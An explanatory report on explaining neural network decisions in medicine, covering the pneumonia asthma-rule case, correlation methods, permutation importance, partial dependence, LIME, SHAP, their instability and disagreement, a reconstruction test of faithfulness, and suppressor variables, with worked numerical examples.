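# Explaining neural network decisions: correlation methods, larger networks, side tasks that produce visualisations, and clinical trust

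## What does it mean to explain a neural network's decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to show people why a computer model gave a particular answer. Most of the work concerns neural networks, which learn from examples and don't produce rules that a person could read. Many of the field's problems come from medicine, because a doctor who acts on a model's output is still responsible for the patient. A pneumonia project from the 1990s, before the field had its name, illustrates most of the difficulties.

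Many pneumonia patients would do as well at home as in hospital, and home treatment costs far less. To identify these patients, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals to build eight models that predicted from the findings at admission who would die. One was a neural network, and another was a rule learner, a program that searches records for if-then statements. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give examples of its rules. One predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60, and another predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5.

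Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, describes an odder rule in a conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). One night the rule learner found that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals then treat them aggressively, sometimes straight in intensive care. That care worked well enough to push their death rate below that of other patients. The rule described the records correctly but would be a terrible guide to admission, since a model that contained it might send asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

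Higher accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the test records came from the same hospitals as the training records. Cooper and colleagues had data only on inpatients, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. They stated this assumption, but it does not hold for patients with asthma.

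The team never saw the asthma pattern inside the neural network, but they inferred that the network had almost certainly learned it because the rule learner had. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that they could have fixed the asthma problem alone, for instance by retraining without the asthmatic patients. They were worried about other patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression instead, a standard statistical model that multiplies each finding by a weight and adds up the results. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

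How much accuracy did this caution cost? The usual yardstick is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. Caruana and colleagues put the network's advantage on the 14,199 patients at about 0.02, and Cooper and colleagues found the error rates of all eight models within one percentage point of each other. On those records, caution was cheap. On a second pneumonia dataset the network scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a lot to give up. (The best model there, according to Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, was a network that also learned to predict related outcomes.)

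Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule, so the story rests on Caruana's later accounts, and the doctors' explanation was an informed guess. But the worry about other patterns looks justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the same records and found two that the 1990s team had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, probably for similar reasons.

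### What a neural network is

The pneumonia network is small enough to describe whole. Its inputs are 63 numbers per patient, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the youngest patient in the training data has an age of 0 and the oldest an age of 1, and asthma is simply 0 or 1. Between the inputs and the output sit eight hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a smooth curve, typically S-shaped. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. The output unit then treats the eight activations in the same way, and its result is the estimated probability of death. In symbols, with s for the curve:

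hⱼ = s(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼ₆₃x₆₃ + bⱼ)

p = s(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₈h₈ + c)

The x's are the inputs, the h's are the activations, and p is the prediction. All the other letters are numbers learned during training.

Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program feeds in a patient's findings, compares the prediction with what happened (0 for survival, 1 for death), and computes the gradient, which is how much the error E would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error: w ← w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Cooper and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 and made 20,000 passes through 9,847 patient records, which took about a day on a workstation. The trained network had roughly 600 weights, and nothing in the procedure requires any of them to mean anything.

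A doctor who asks why the network rated a patient as low risk would not find the answer in its 600 numbers. In logistic regression, asthma has one weight, which is the same for every patient. In the network, asthma feeds into all eight hidden units, and its effect on the final score is approximately the sum of eight products of the form vⱼ × slopeⱼ × wⱼ. Here wⱼ is the weight from asthma into unit j, and slopeⱼ is the steepness of that unit's S-shaped curve at the point set by the patient's other findings. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so the same weights can make asthma matter a great deal for one patient and hardly at all for another. They can even make asthma raise one patient's risk and lower another's. No one assigned meanings to the hidden units either, such as frailty for the fifth or infection for the sixth.

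Cooper and colleagues called neural networks an effective "black-box" procedure, but counted it as a weakness that people could neither easily inspect a trained network nor add medical knowledge that the data lacked. Networks that analyse X-rays work on the same principle, but they take in pixels and have many hidden layers and, commonly, millions of weights.

In a sense, anyone who has a network's weights already has a complete account of any decision it makes, but that account is useless to a person. An explanation has to be shorter than the full calculation, so it has to leave something out.

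### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output for one patient. A global explanation concerns how the model behaves across patients in general. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted offers both, because its score (the logarithm of the odds of death) is a plain sum:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of findings

Each f is a curve that a doctor can view on a graph. The age curve is flat up to about 50, rises slowly to 66 and then climbs steeply to 90. It is a global explanation of how the model uses age. Caruana and colleagues give a local explanation from a similar model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. The model gave one patient a probability of 0.93, and the largest contributions came from 40 hospital visits on record and 19 inpatient stays in the past year.

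The difference matters for catching errors. Anyone who reads through the pneumonia curves will find the asthma problem, while a doctor who sees only local explanations will find it only if an asthmatic patient arrives and the doctor is paying attention.

Both of those models are inherently interpretable, meaning they were designed so that people can read the computation itself. The readable pneumonia model did not perform worse as a result. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method. But a model with readable parts can still be too large to understand as a whole. The rule learner's models in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules. Each rule makes sense on its own, but few doctors could hold 200 in mind at once.

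A post hoc explanation is an extra calculation on a model that its developers trained without considering how to explain it. The most familiar clinical example is the heatmap, which might use a warm-coloured patch on a chest scan to mark where a program detected a nodule. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, post hoc methods dominate clinical practice because so many deployed tools are black boxes.

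A post hoc explanation is separate from the model it explains, so the two can disagree. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. For example, some models that seemed to detect pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung, were relying on the chest drains visible in X-rays of treated patients. A heatmap that marks the drain is faithful but implausible, and it shows a radiologist that the model relies on a sign of treatment. If the heatmap for the same model marked the edge of the collapsed lung instead, it would look right to the radiologist but misrepresent the model.

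A radiologist can judge by eye whether an explanation is plausible, but checking whether it is faithful requires comparing it with the model's own computation. The review therefore treats a plausible but unfaithful explanation as arguably the more worrying failure. The asthma rule, by contrast, was perfectly faithful, because it was part of the model, but so implausible that people questioned it. A method that adjusted its explanations to match medical expectations would have hidden the rule.

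### Who wants an explanation, and what for

*A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation has to fit both its recipient and the recipient's reason for asking. A developer wants to find and correct errors, so the explanation should be faithful and preferably global, but it need not be pretty. The pneumonia team, for example, could remove the asthma rule as soon as they read it.

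A clinician must decide quickly whether to follow a model's output for a particular patient, and a prediction alone gives little basis for deciding. The radiology review compares it to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%." Clinicians are also well placed to notice when a model relies on something anatomically absurd and to tell its developers. However, Combi and colleagues suggest that experienced users need explanations less often, perhaps mainly for rare or unexpected results. Researchers disagree about whether clinicians need explanations at all from a model that has passed rigorous tests.

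A patient the hospital is sending home might reasonably want to know which facts about them led to that advice, explained in words they can understand without medical training. The answer can help them decide whether to accept the plan, question it or get a second opinion. It might also reveal a mistake, such as an asthma diagnosis missing from the record.

Regulators, who don't make decisions about individual patients, want to know whether a manufacturer understands its product well enough to sell it and what users have been told. The radiology review describes their demands as fairly general, covering meaningful information about the system's logic and likely consequences but not necessarily its full internal mechanics or any particular explanation method.

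None of these people can tell from an explanation alone whether a model is right. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths should use a model in which asthma lowers risk, because asthma does lower risk among patients who receive the usual care. The same model is wrong for deciding whom to admit. An explanation can reveal the pattern, but someone still has to judge whether it suits the model's intended use.

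### From printed rules to XAI

The earliest medical AI programs could explain their decisions fairly well. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules that its builders had written by hand, and it could print the rules that had led to a diagnosis. Combi and colleagues trace the demand for explanation back to such expert systems, whose users wanted to know why the program was proposing a particular diagnosis or treatment. MYCIN's printout was faithful almost automatically, because it listed the same rules the program had used to reach the diagnosis. The drawback was that human experts had to supply every rule.

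Machine learning removed that labour, but neural networks also removed the printout. During the 1990s some researchers tried to extract readable rules from trained networks. The problem became much more pressing in the 2010s, when deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, overtook older methods at recognising images and spread into radiology. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a research programme called Explainable AI to develop models that people could understand without giving up much performance. The phrase is older, but the DARPA programme made it and the abbreviation XAI the usual names for the field.

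This report considers three technical approaches to explaining a network's decisions. The first is correlation, which uses methods from data science to measure how a network's output or internal activations vary with its inputs. The second is to enlarge the network, in the hope that a bigger one will separate its concepts more cleanly or be able to describe its reasons in words. The third is to add side tasks, so that the network learns to produce both a diagnosis and something a doctor can inspect, such as a list of findings or an image of the evidence.

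## How do correlation-based methods say which inputs mattered?

Someone who can't interpret a network's weights can still run the network on many patients and see how its output varies with their findings. This requires only patient records and the ability to query the model. The simplest version is a table of correlations between each finding and the output. The more elaborate methods (permutation importance, partial dependence, LIME and SHAP) are easiest to understand as ways to fix that table's shortcomings.

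### Correlation and regression

The correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For one input x and the network's output y, over a set of patients, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The coefficient is 1 if the output rises in perfect step with the input, −1 if it falls in perfect step, and 0 if there is no straight-line trend. Because r involves only one input at a time, it can credit an input that the network ignores. If blood pressure rises with age and the network uses only age, blood pressure will still correlate with the output.

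Linear regression mostly solves this problem by fitting all the inputs at once. It finds the weights in

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

that bring ŷ as close as possible to the network's output, measured by squared error. Each weight estimates how much the output changes with one input while the others stay fixed, so blood pressure would get a weight near zero. (Regression weights have traps of their own. For example, an input unrelated to the disease can earn a large weight by cancelling noise in another input, which makes it a suppressor variable.)

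Neither method can detect an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a drug protects patients who have a certain heart condition and harms everyone else. A model predicts a risk of 0.10 for patients with both the drug and the condition, 0.10 for patients with neither, and 0.30 for patients with only one of them. If the four groups are equally large, the average risk is 0.20 with the drug and 0.20 without it. The drug and the condition both have zero correlation with the output and zero regression weight, even though they are the only inputs the model uses and starting or stopping the drug changes every patient's predicted risk by 0.20.

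### Permutation importance

Permutation importance catches this case. The idea goes back to Breiman in 2001, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) defines it as the increase in a model's loss (its average error) when someone shuffles one input. The researcher first measures the loss on a set of test patients, then shuffles the drug column so that each patient receives some other patient's entry, and runs the model again:

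importance of input j = average of L(y, f(X with column j shuffled)) − L(y, f(X))

Here L is the loss, y now stands for the true outcomes, and the average is over several shuffles. In the drug example, shuffling gives half the patients a wrong entry, which changes each of their predictions by 0.20. If the original risks were correct, the mean squared error rises by ½ × 0.20² = 0.02. The drug therefore gets a positive importance despite its zero correlation.

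The number doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, though. In the pneumonia data, it might have shown that asthma mattered but not that asthma lowered the predicted risk. It can also mislead when inputs are correlated. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) explains that a model that loses one input to shuffling can recover much of the same information from another input that correlates with it. Two such inputs can each look dispensable even when the model depends heavily on having one of them.

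### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot does show direction. To draw one for age, a researcher sets every patient's age to 40, leaves their other findings alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, the other inputs of patient i)

This curve is post hoc, unlike the age curve in the readable pneumonia model. It averages the behaviour of a model that may work quite differently inside.

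Such a curve can still expose a bad model. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, predicted lung cancer from the records of British general practices, where only about 0.6% of patients had the disease. They trained each type of model on several sets of 13,460 patients. One set contained equal numbers of people with and without cancer. Another kept the original proportions, so only 82 of its patients had cancer. When a small neural network was trained on the balanced set, its predicted risk rose with smoking, as expected. The version trained on the original proportions predicted the highest risk for heavy ex-smokers, above current heavy smokers, which a doctor would notice at once.

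Averaging hides interactions, however, as in the drug example, where the curve is flat at 0.20. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) show in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that when inputs are independent and average zero, a term that multiplies two of them has no effect on any one-input curve. They also prove that if the inputs are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best summary of the model among all those that treat inputs separately. This guarantee does not hold when inputs depend on each other. For example, setting everyone's age to 90 creates 90-year-olds with the blood tests of 20-year-olds, and the model's predictions for such people may be arbitrary.

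### LIME

The methods so far give global explanations, while a clinician usually wants a local one. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, name LIME and SHAP as the common tools for local explanations. Both give each input a number, called a feature attribution, for how much it contributed to an output.

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. It starts from the patient's record and creates many altered copies, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the patient. It then fits a linear regression to the results. The regression minimises

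Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_M z_M

Each z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's prediction for it, π(z) is its weight, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the regression simple. The coefficients β are the explanation. The reasoning is that even a very curved function looks roughly straight close up.

One problem with LIME is that its scores can depend on how it weights the samples it generates. Suppose an invented model predicts a risk of 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 0.10 for a patient with either one alone, and 0.60 for a patient with both. To explain the 0.60, LIME generates all four combinations equally often and fits a linear model with no penalty. If it weights the combinations equally, fever and cough get 0.30 each. If the weight halves with each symptom that differs from the patient's, they get about 0.37 each. If it ignores the combination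 with neither symptom, they get 0.50 each.

None of these answers is wrong, because the problem doesn't determine how fast the weight should fall. With equal weighting, the line also predicts 0.50 for the patient it is meant to explain, while the model predicted 0.60. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's users choose its weights by rule of thumb and that its contributions need not add up to the prediction.

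### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's alternative is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for this patient and its average prediction.

Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough. The model's expected risk is 0.10 with no information about the patient, 0.30 given only the fever, 0.20 given only the cough, and 0.60 given both. The share of the 0.50 rise credited to each finding depends on which is added first, so Shapley's rule averages each finding's share over every possible order.

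| Order | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Cough, then fever | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Fever gets 0.30 and cough gets 0.20, which together account for the whole rise. For M inputs, with v(S) as the expected output when the model knows only the inputs in the set S, the formula is

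φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is ½, as in the table.

Shapley values include the effects of interactions between inputs without showing them separately. Fever adds 0.20 and cough adds 0.10 when each comes first, and having both adds another 0.20. The rule splits this extra 0.20 equally, so 0.10 of fever's 0.30 depends on the cough. A clinician who sees only "fever: 0.30" can't tell this. In the drug example, a patient with both the drug and the condition gets −0.05 for each.

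The main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the contributions, plus the baseline, equal the model's prediction.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

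For a linear model with independent inputs, the theorem implies that each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average, wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ).

Exact calculation is rarely possible, because M inputs form 2^M sets. The 63 inputs of the pneumonia network would form about nine quintillion. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, tries a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. This is LIME's procedure with a different weight, namely

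π(S) = (M − 1) / [(number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

and without LIME's penalty. With this weight and enough samples the regression recovers the Shapley values. Models made of decision trees have a faster version called TreeSHAP. Lundberg and Lee also describe one for deep networks that passes contributions backwards through the layers, as some methods for explaining images do.

### Choices that come before the numbers

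A network with an input for cough cannot run with that input blank. To calculate its output from fever alone, someone has to choose a comparison group, a rule for filling in the missing inputs, and whether that rule should treat the inputs as independent. The uniqueness theorem applies only after those choices have fixed v.

The 0.30 for fever can come from the invented fever-and-cough model and a comparison group of ten patients. Five have neither symptom, three have only a cough, one has only a fever and one has both. The baseline is the model's average prediction for these patients, 0.10. To find the expected risk when only the fever is known, the program keeps the fever and takes the cough entry from each of the ten patients in turn. The model predicts 0.60 for the four entries with a cough and 0.10 for the six without, so the average is 0.30. The same procedure gives 0.20 when only the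 cough is known.

This model treats the two symptoms in exactly the same way. Fever gets more credit than cough only because it is rarer in the comparison group. Other choices give other answers for the same model, patient and prediction:

| Comparison group and filling rule | Baseline | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten patients, inputs treated as independent | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All ten patients, borrowing only from those who share the known symptom | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
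| The five patients with neither symptom | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The four patients with a cough | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.60. In a clinic where everyone coughs, the cough doesn't explain why this patient's risk is unusual, so the zero in the last row makes sense. But a doctor who read it as proof that the model ignores coughs would be wrong.

The rule about independence hardly matters in this example, because fever and cough are almost unrelated among the ten patients. In real clinical data it can matter a lot, and researchers disagree about which rule to prefer. Treating inputs as independent means running the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a very high blood sugar with a normal long-term sugar test. Filling in missing values only from similar patients avoids most of these combinations, but it can assign importance to an input the model never uses, because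 that input carries information about one it does use. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second rule, then assume independence to simplify the computation. They also allow a cruder shortcut that replaces each missing input with its average. In this example, that would set cough to 0.4, although each patient either has a cough or does not.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes both positions. Aas and colleagues call Shapley values inaccurate when they treat dependent features as independent, while Chen and colleagues argue that the two rules answer different questions. The second view seems right. A developer who wants to know what the model computes should usually prefer the independent version, even though it tests the model on unrealistic patients. Someone who wants to know what the patient's findings reveal about the prediction should prefer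 the version that accounts for dependence.

### How far the methods agree

Attribution methods involve so many choices that some disagreement between them is inevitable. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means they rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The paper adds that a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline and filling rule, since otherwise they compute different quantities. That is a fair point, but a hospital that receives two conflicting lists of reasons still has to decide what to do with them.

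In a clinical example, Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan combined 353,680 records to predict diabetes and ranked 12 inputs. High blood pressure came first by SHAP and last by permutation importance. They attribute the SHAP ranking to combinations of high blood pressure with high cholesterol and hypertension, and the permutation ranking to other inputs compensating for the shuffled one. Hypertension is another name for high blood pressure, so the model could plausibly do without one of the two columns.

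The rest of the paper's evidence is weak. The overall rank correlation between SHAP and permutation importance was −0.46, but with only 12 inputs this could easily be chance. The abstract and introduction also give conflicting figures for how much the methods agree.

Sometimes the methods agree. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* reports that SHAP and LIME both ranked the same three inputs highest: the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, diabetes, and age. It takes this as strong evidence that these are the core predictors regardless of method. But *How do features act in an individual prediction?* points out that agreement between two methods does not prove that either is faithful. SHAP and LIME both usually vary inputs as though they were independent, so the same unrealistic patients could distort both rankings.

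### How stable they are

More worryingly, SHAP can give different explanations for the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the case fixed and reran the explanation with different random samples of 100 comparison records. In one example, a model rejected a loan application with high confidence. The first run gave the loan's size, its duration and existing credit lines as the top three reasons, while the second gave savings, checking account status and credit history. An applicant who wanted to know what to change would get entirely different advice from the two runs.

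Hwang and colleagues found substantial disagreement among SHAP explanations across several datasets, including one of 392 diabetes patients, even when the model was confident. On smaller datasets, retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, while on larger ones the reverse was true. Summarising the comparison records into clusters made reruns more alike, but the results could then differ sharply from those based on the full training data, so the added stability can come partly from calculating something different. The researchers recommend treating a single SHAP result as one draw from a distribution. They don't attribute all of the variation to the choice of comparison records, because they could not control all of the randomness inside Kernel SHAP.

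LIME appears to be less stable than SHAP. Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP across repeated runs when explaining one income model's predictions for 120 people, though the two methods had unequal computing budgets. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also reports an advantage for SHAP on several datasets, including diabetes and heart disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, suggests that LIME's instability may partly explain why anaesthesia researchers use SHAP more.

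Patel also tested the effect of replacing exact ages with the midpoints of age bands before they reached the model, a step few people would consider part of the explanation. Across versions of the test, SHAP's number for age changed a lot for between 45% and 94% of people while the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed the same. The order of the inputs barely changed, so a reader who looked only at the top few reasons would have noticed little. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, banding the ages is equivalent to explaining a person of a slightly different age against a slightly different comparison group, so some of the change is a correct response to different inputs.

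Retraining a model can also change how its inputs rank in importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared pairs of inputs across models trained with different random seeds. The order was unstable for 41% of pairs under TreeSHAP and for 91% under permutation importance. Of the 180 pairs unstable under TreeSHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, which suggests that correlated inputs cause most of the instability. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, the trained model can rely on either one.

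Rai and colleagues found even less overlap in their lung cancer models. They compared the top ten inputs for 100 patients between models trained on the balanced set and models trained on data with the original proportions. With both LIME and SHAP, fewer than 10% of the inputs kept the same rank. For one patient with lung cancer, LIME's coefficient for age fell from 0.15 to 0.01.

These figures show less about LIME and SHAP than they seem to, because the models themselves were different, and some had clearly learned worse patterns from the 82 cancers. A faithful explanation ought to change when the model does. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* argues instead that an explanation deserves clinical trust only if it stays the same when the model changes. That would be a sensible requirement for a claim about hepatitis, but it is the wrong test for a claim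 about why one particular model classified a patient as it did.

### Judging an explanation by what it can predict

A method can also be stable without being faithful, since one that always returned the same list would be perfectly stable. In September 2026 Selbæk and Hammer proposed a more direct test, which is to try to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation. This should be possible if the explanation describes how the model uses its inputs.

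Their procedure turns every explanation into a set of curves, one per input. Partial dependence already supplies curves. For SHAP and LIME, they group patients by the value of an input and average its attributions within each group. They then add the curves together:

g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_M(x_M)

The score is R² = 1 − Σ[f(x) − g(x)]² / Σ[f(x) − f̄]², where f̄ is the model's average prediction, calculated on patients or cases that were not used to produce the explanation. A score of 1 means that the explanation reproduces the model perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. Only the constant in g is fitted to the model's predictions, so a clever fitting procedure cannot make up for a poor explanation.

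Selbæk and Hammer applied the test to four types of model, including a small neural network, on 13 real datasets. Three of the datasets concerned diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer. They also tested accumulated local effects (ALE), a method related to partial dependence that varies each input only within narrow ranges to avoid unrealistic combinations of inputs.

| Method | Match with the model (R²) | Match after scrambling the curves (R²) | Prediction of the true outcome (AUC) |
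|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.71 | −0.74 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 | 0.845 |

Scores collapsed after scrambling, which shows that a meaningless explanation cannot score well. LIME scored low partly because of scale. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed each curve to be rescaled, LIME's score rose to 0.76, still below the others.

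SHAP's lead over partial dependence varies with the data. On artificial datasets with independent inputs, SHAP scored slightly lower (by 0.005), as the theory predicts. On the real datasets, where inputs depend on each other, it scored 0.096 higher on average and did better on 12 of the 13. Selbæk and Hammer had excluded one further dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on it with one type of model that the result dominated the averages.

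In the same study, Selbæk and Hammer tested other measures of explanation quality by checking whether they gave an intact explanation a better score than a damaged one. Two common measures, complexity and sparseness, usually gave the damaged version the better score. Both favour explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, whether or not those are the right ones. The new test scored the intact explanation better 97% of the time, about the same as an older measure called faithfulness correlation, so Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that theirs is the best available.

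The largest limitation of partial dependence is that adding up one-input curves leaves out interactions. In the fever-and-cough model, the curves give the patient a total of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40, but the model's actual prediction is 0.60. SHAP's numbers for that patient do add up to 0.60, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because any invented numbers with the right total would pass the same check. The sum also cannot provide a prediction for the next patient, who has a fever and no cough.

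Selbæk and Hammer think their results lean towards using an accurate black box with explanations instead of an inherently interpretable model. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, and the predictor built from SHAP, which added up one curve per input, came close at 0.895. But an interpretable model of the same form, fitted directly to the outcomes, scored 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' 0.017 advantage over that model to interactions between inputs. If they are right, the SHAP curves omit the interactions that made the black boxes more accurate.

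## When do correlation-based explanations mislead?

A feature attribution can describe a model accurately and still give a false impression of the disease. The clearest cases involve suppressor variables, which are inputs that get a weight only because they cancel noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of age and blood pressure. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also tends to rise with age in healthy people, so a reading that is worrying at 30 may be ordinary at 70. A good model subtracts the part of the reading that comes from age, so age gets a weight even though it is unrelated to the disease.

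### A worked example

Let y be the severity of the disease and n the ordinary effect of age on blood pressure. The two are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model receives two inputs:

x₁ = y + n (the blood pressure reading)

x₂ = n (the effect of age)

The model f = x₁ − x₂, with weights 1 and −1, equals (y + n) − n = y, so it predicts the disease perfectly. But the covariance of x₂ with y is the covariance of n with y, which is 0, so age has no correlation with the disease and can't predict it alone. Blood pressure alone explains half of the variation in y, and adding age raises this to all of it.

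Anyone who took the weight of −1 as a fact about the disease would conclude that age protects against it. In 2014 Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Here x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1:

x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The result, (1, 0), gives all the credit to blood pressure and none to age. Each number is the covariance between one input and the model's output, which is the correlation coefficient before scaling. The correction therefore returns to the crudest method and, like a table of correlations, misses interactions and can credit inputs the model ignores.

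### Which methods credit suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what the popular methods do in a slightly more general version of this problem. The outcome is one of two classes, and the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best possible classifier then has weights in the ratio

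w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The suppressor gets a weight if and only if the noise in the two inputs is correlated. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative input, so looking only at the top few inputs does not filter it out.

Wilming and colleagues show that whenever c is not zero, permutation importance, partial dependence, LIME, SHAP and the gradient (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly) all assign the suppressor non-zero importance. So does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from a baseline input to the real one. The table shows the results of several of these methods on the blood pressure example. The SHAP rows are for a patient with y = 1 and n = 2, so x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the prediction is 1.

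| Method | Blood pressure (x₁) | Age (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight or gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| SHAP, inputs treated as independent | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, missing inputs filled in from similar patients | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Covariance times weights | 1 | 0 |

Filling in missing inputs from similar patients reduces the credit to age but doesn't remove it. (That row assumes y and n follow normal distributions.)

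Counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input that alter the output, have the same problem. For this patient, the smallest change that brings the prediction down to 0 lowers blood pressure (x₁) by 0.5 and raises age (x₂) by 0.5, which makes little sense as medical advice.

Besides the covariance correction, two other methods give the suppressor no importance. An M-plot averages the model's predictions over patients who actually have a given value of an input, and FIRM measures how much that average varies across values. Both account for how the inputs vary together, but this isn't enough by itself, because the second version of SHAP does the same and still gives the suppressor importance. The proofs cover only a linear problem with two inputs, and M-plots can mislead when inputs interact.

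Linear regression does no better than SHAP here, although many people regard it as inherently interpretable. A reader can see the weights, but can't understand why an input has a weight of −1 without knowing how the inputs relate to each other.

### True to the model or true to the data

The model does use x₂, however, and its predictions get worse if x₂ is deleted. An attribution of −1 therefore correctly describes how the model uses x₂, but not how x₂ relates to the disease. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) formally distinguish the inputs that influence the model, {x₁, x₂}, from those with a statistical relation to the outcome, {x₁}. They argue that only inputs in the second set should count as important.

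The reply is right about faithfulness. If Selbæk and Hammer's test rebuilt the model's predictions from the weights (1, −1), the score would be a perfect 1, but it would be 0 if the test used the corrected weights (1, 0).

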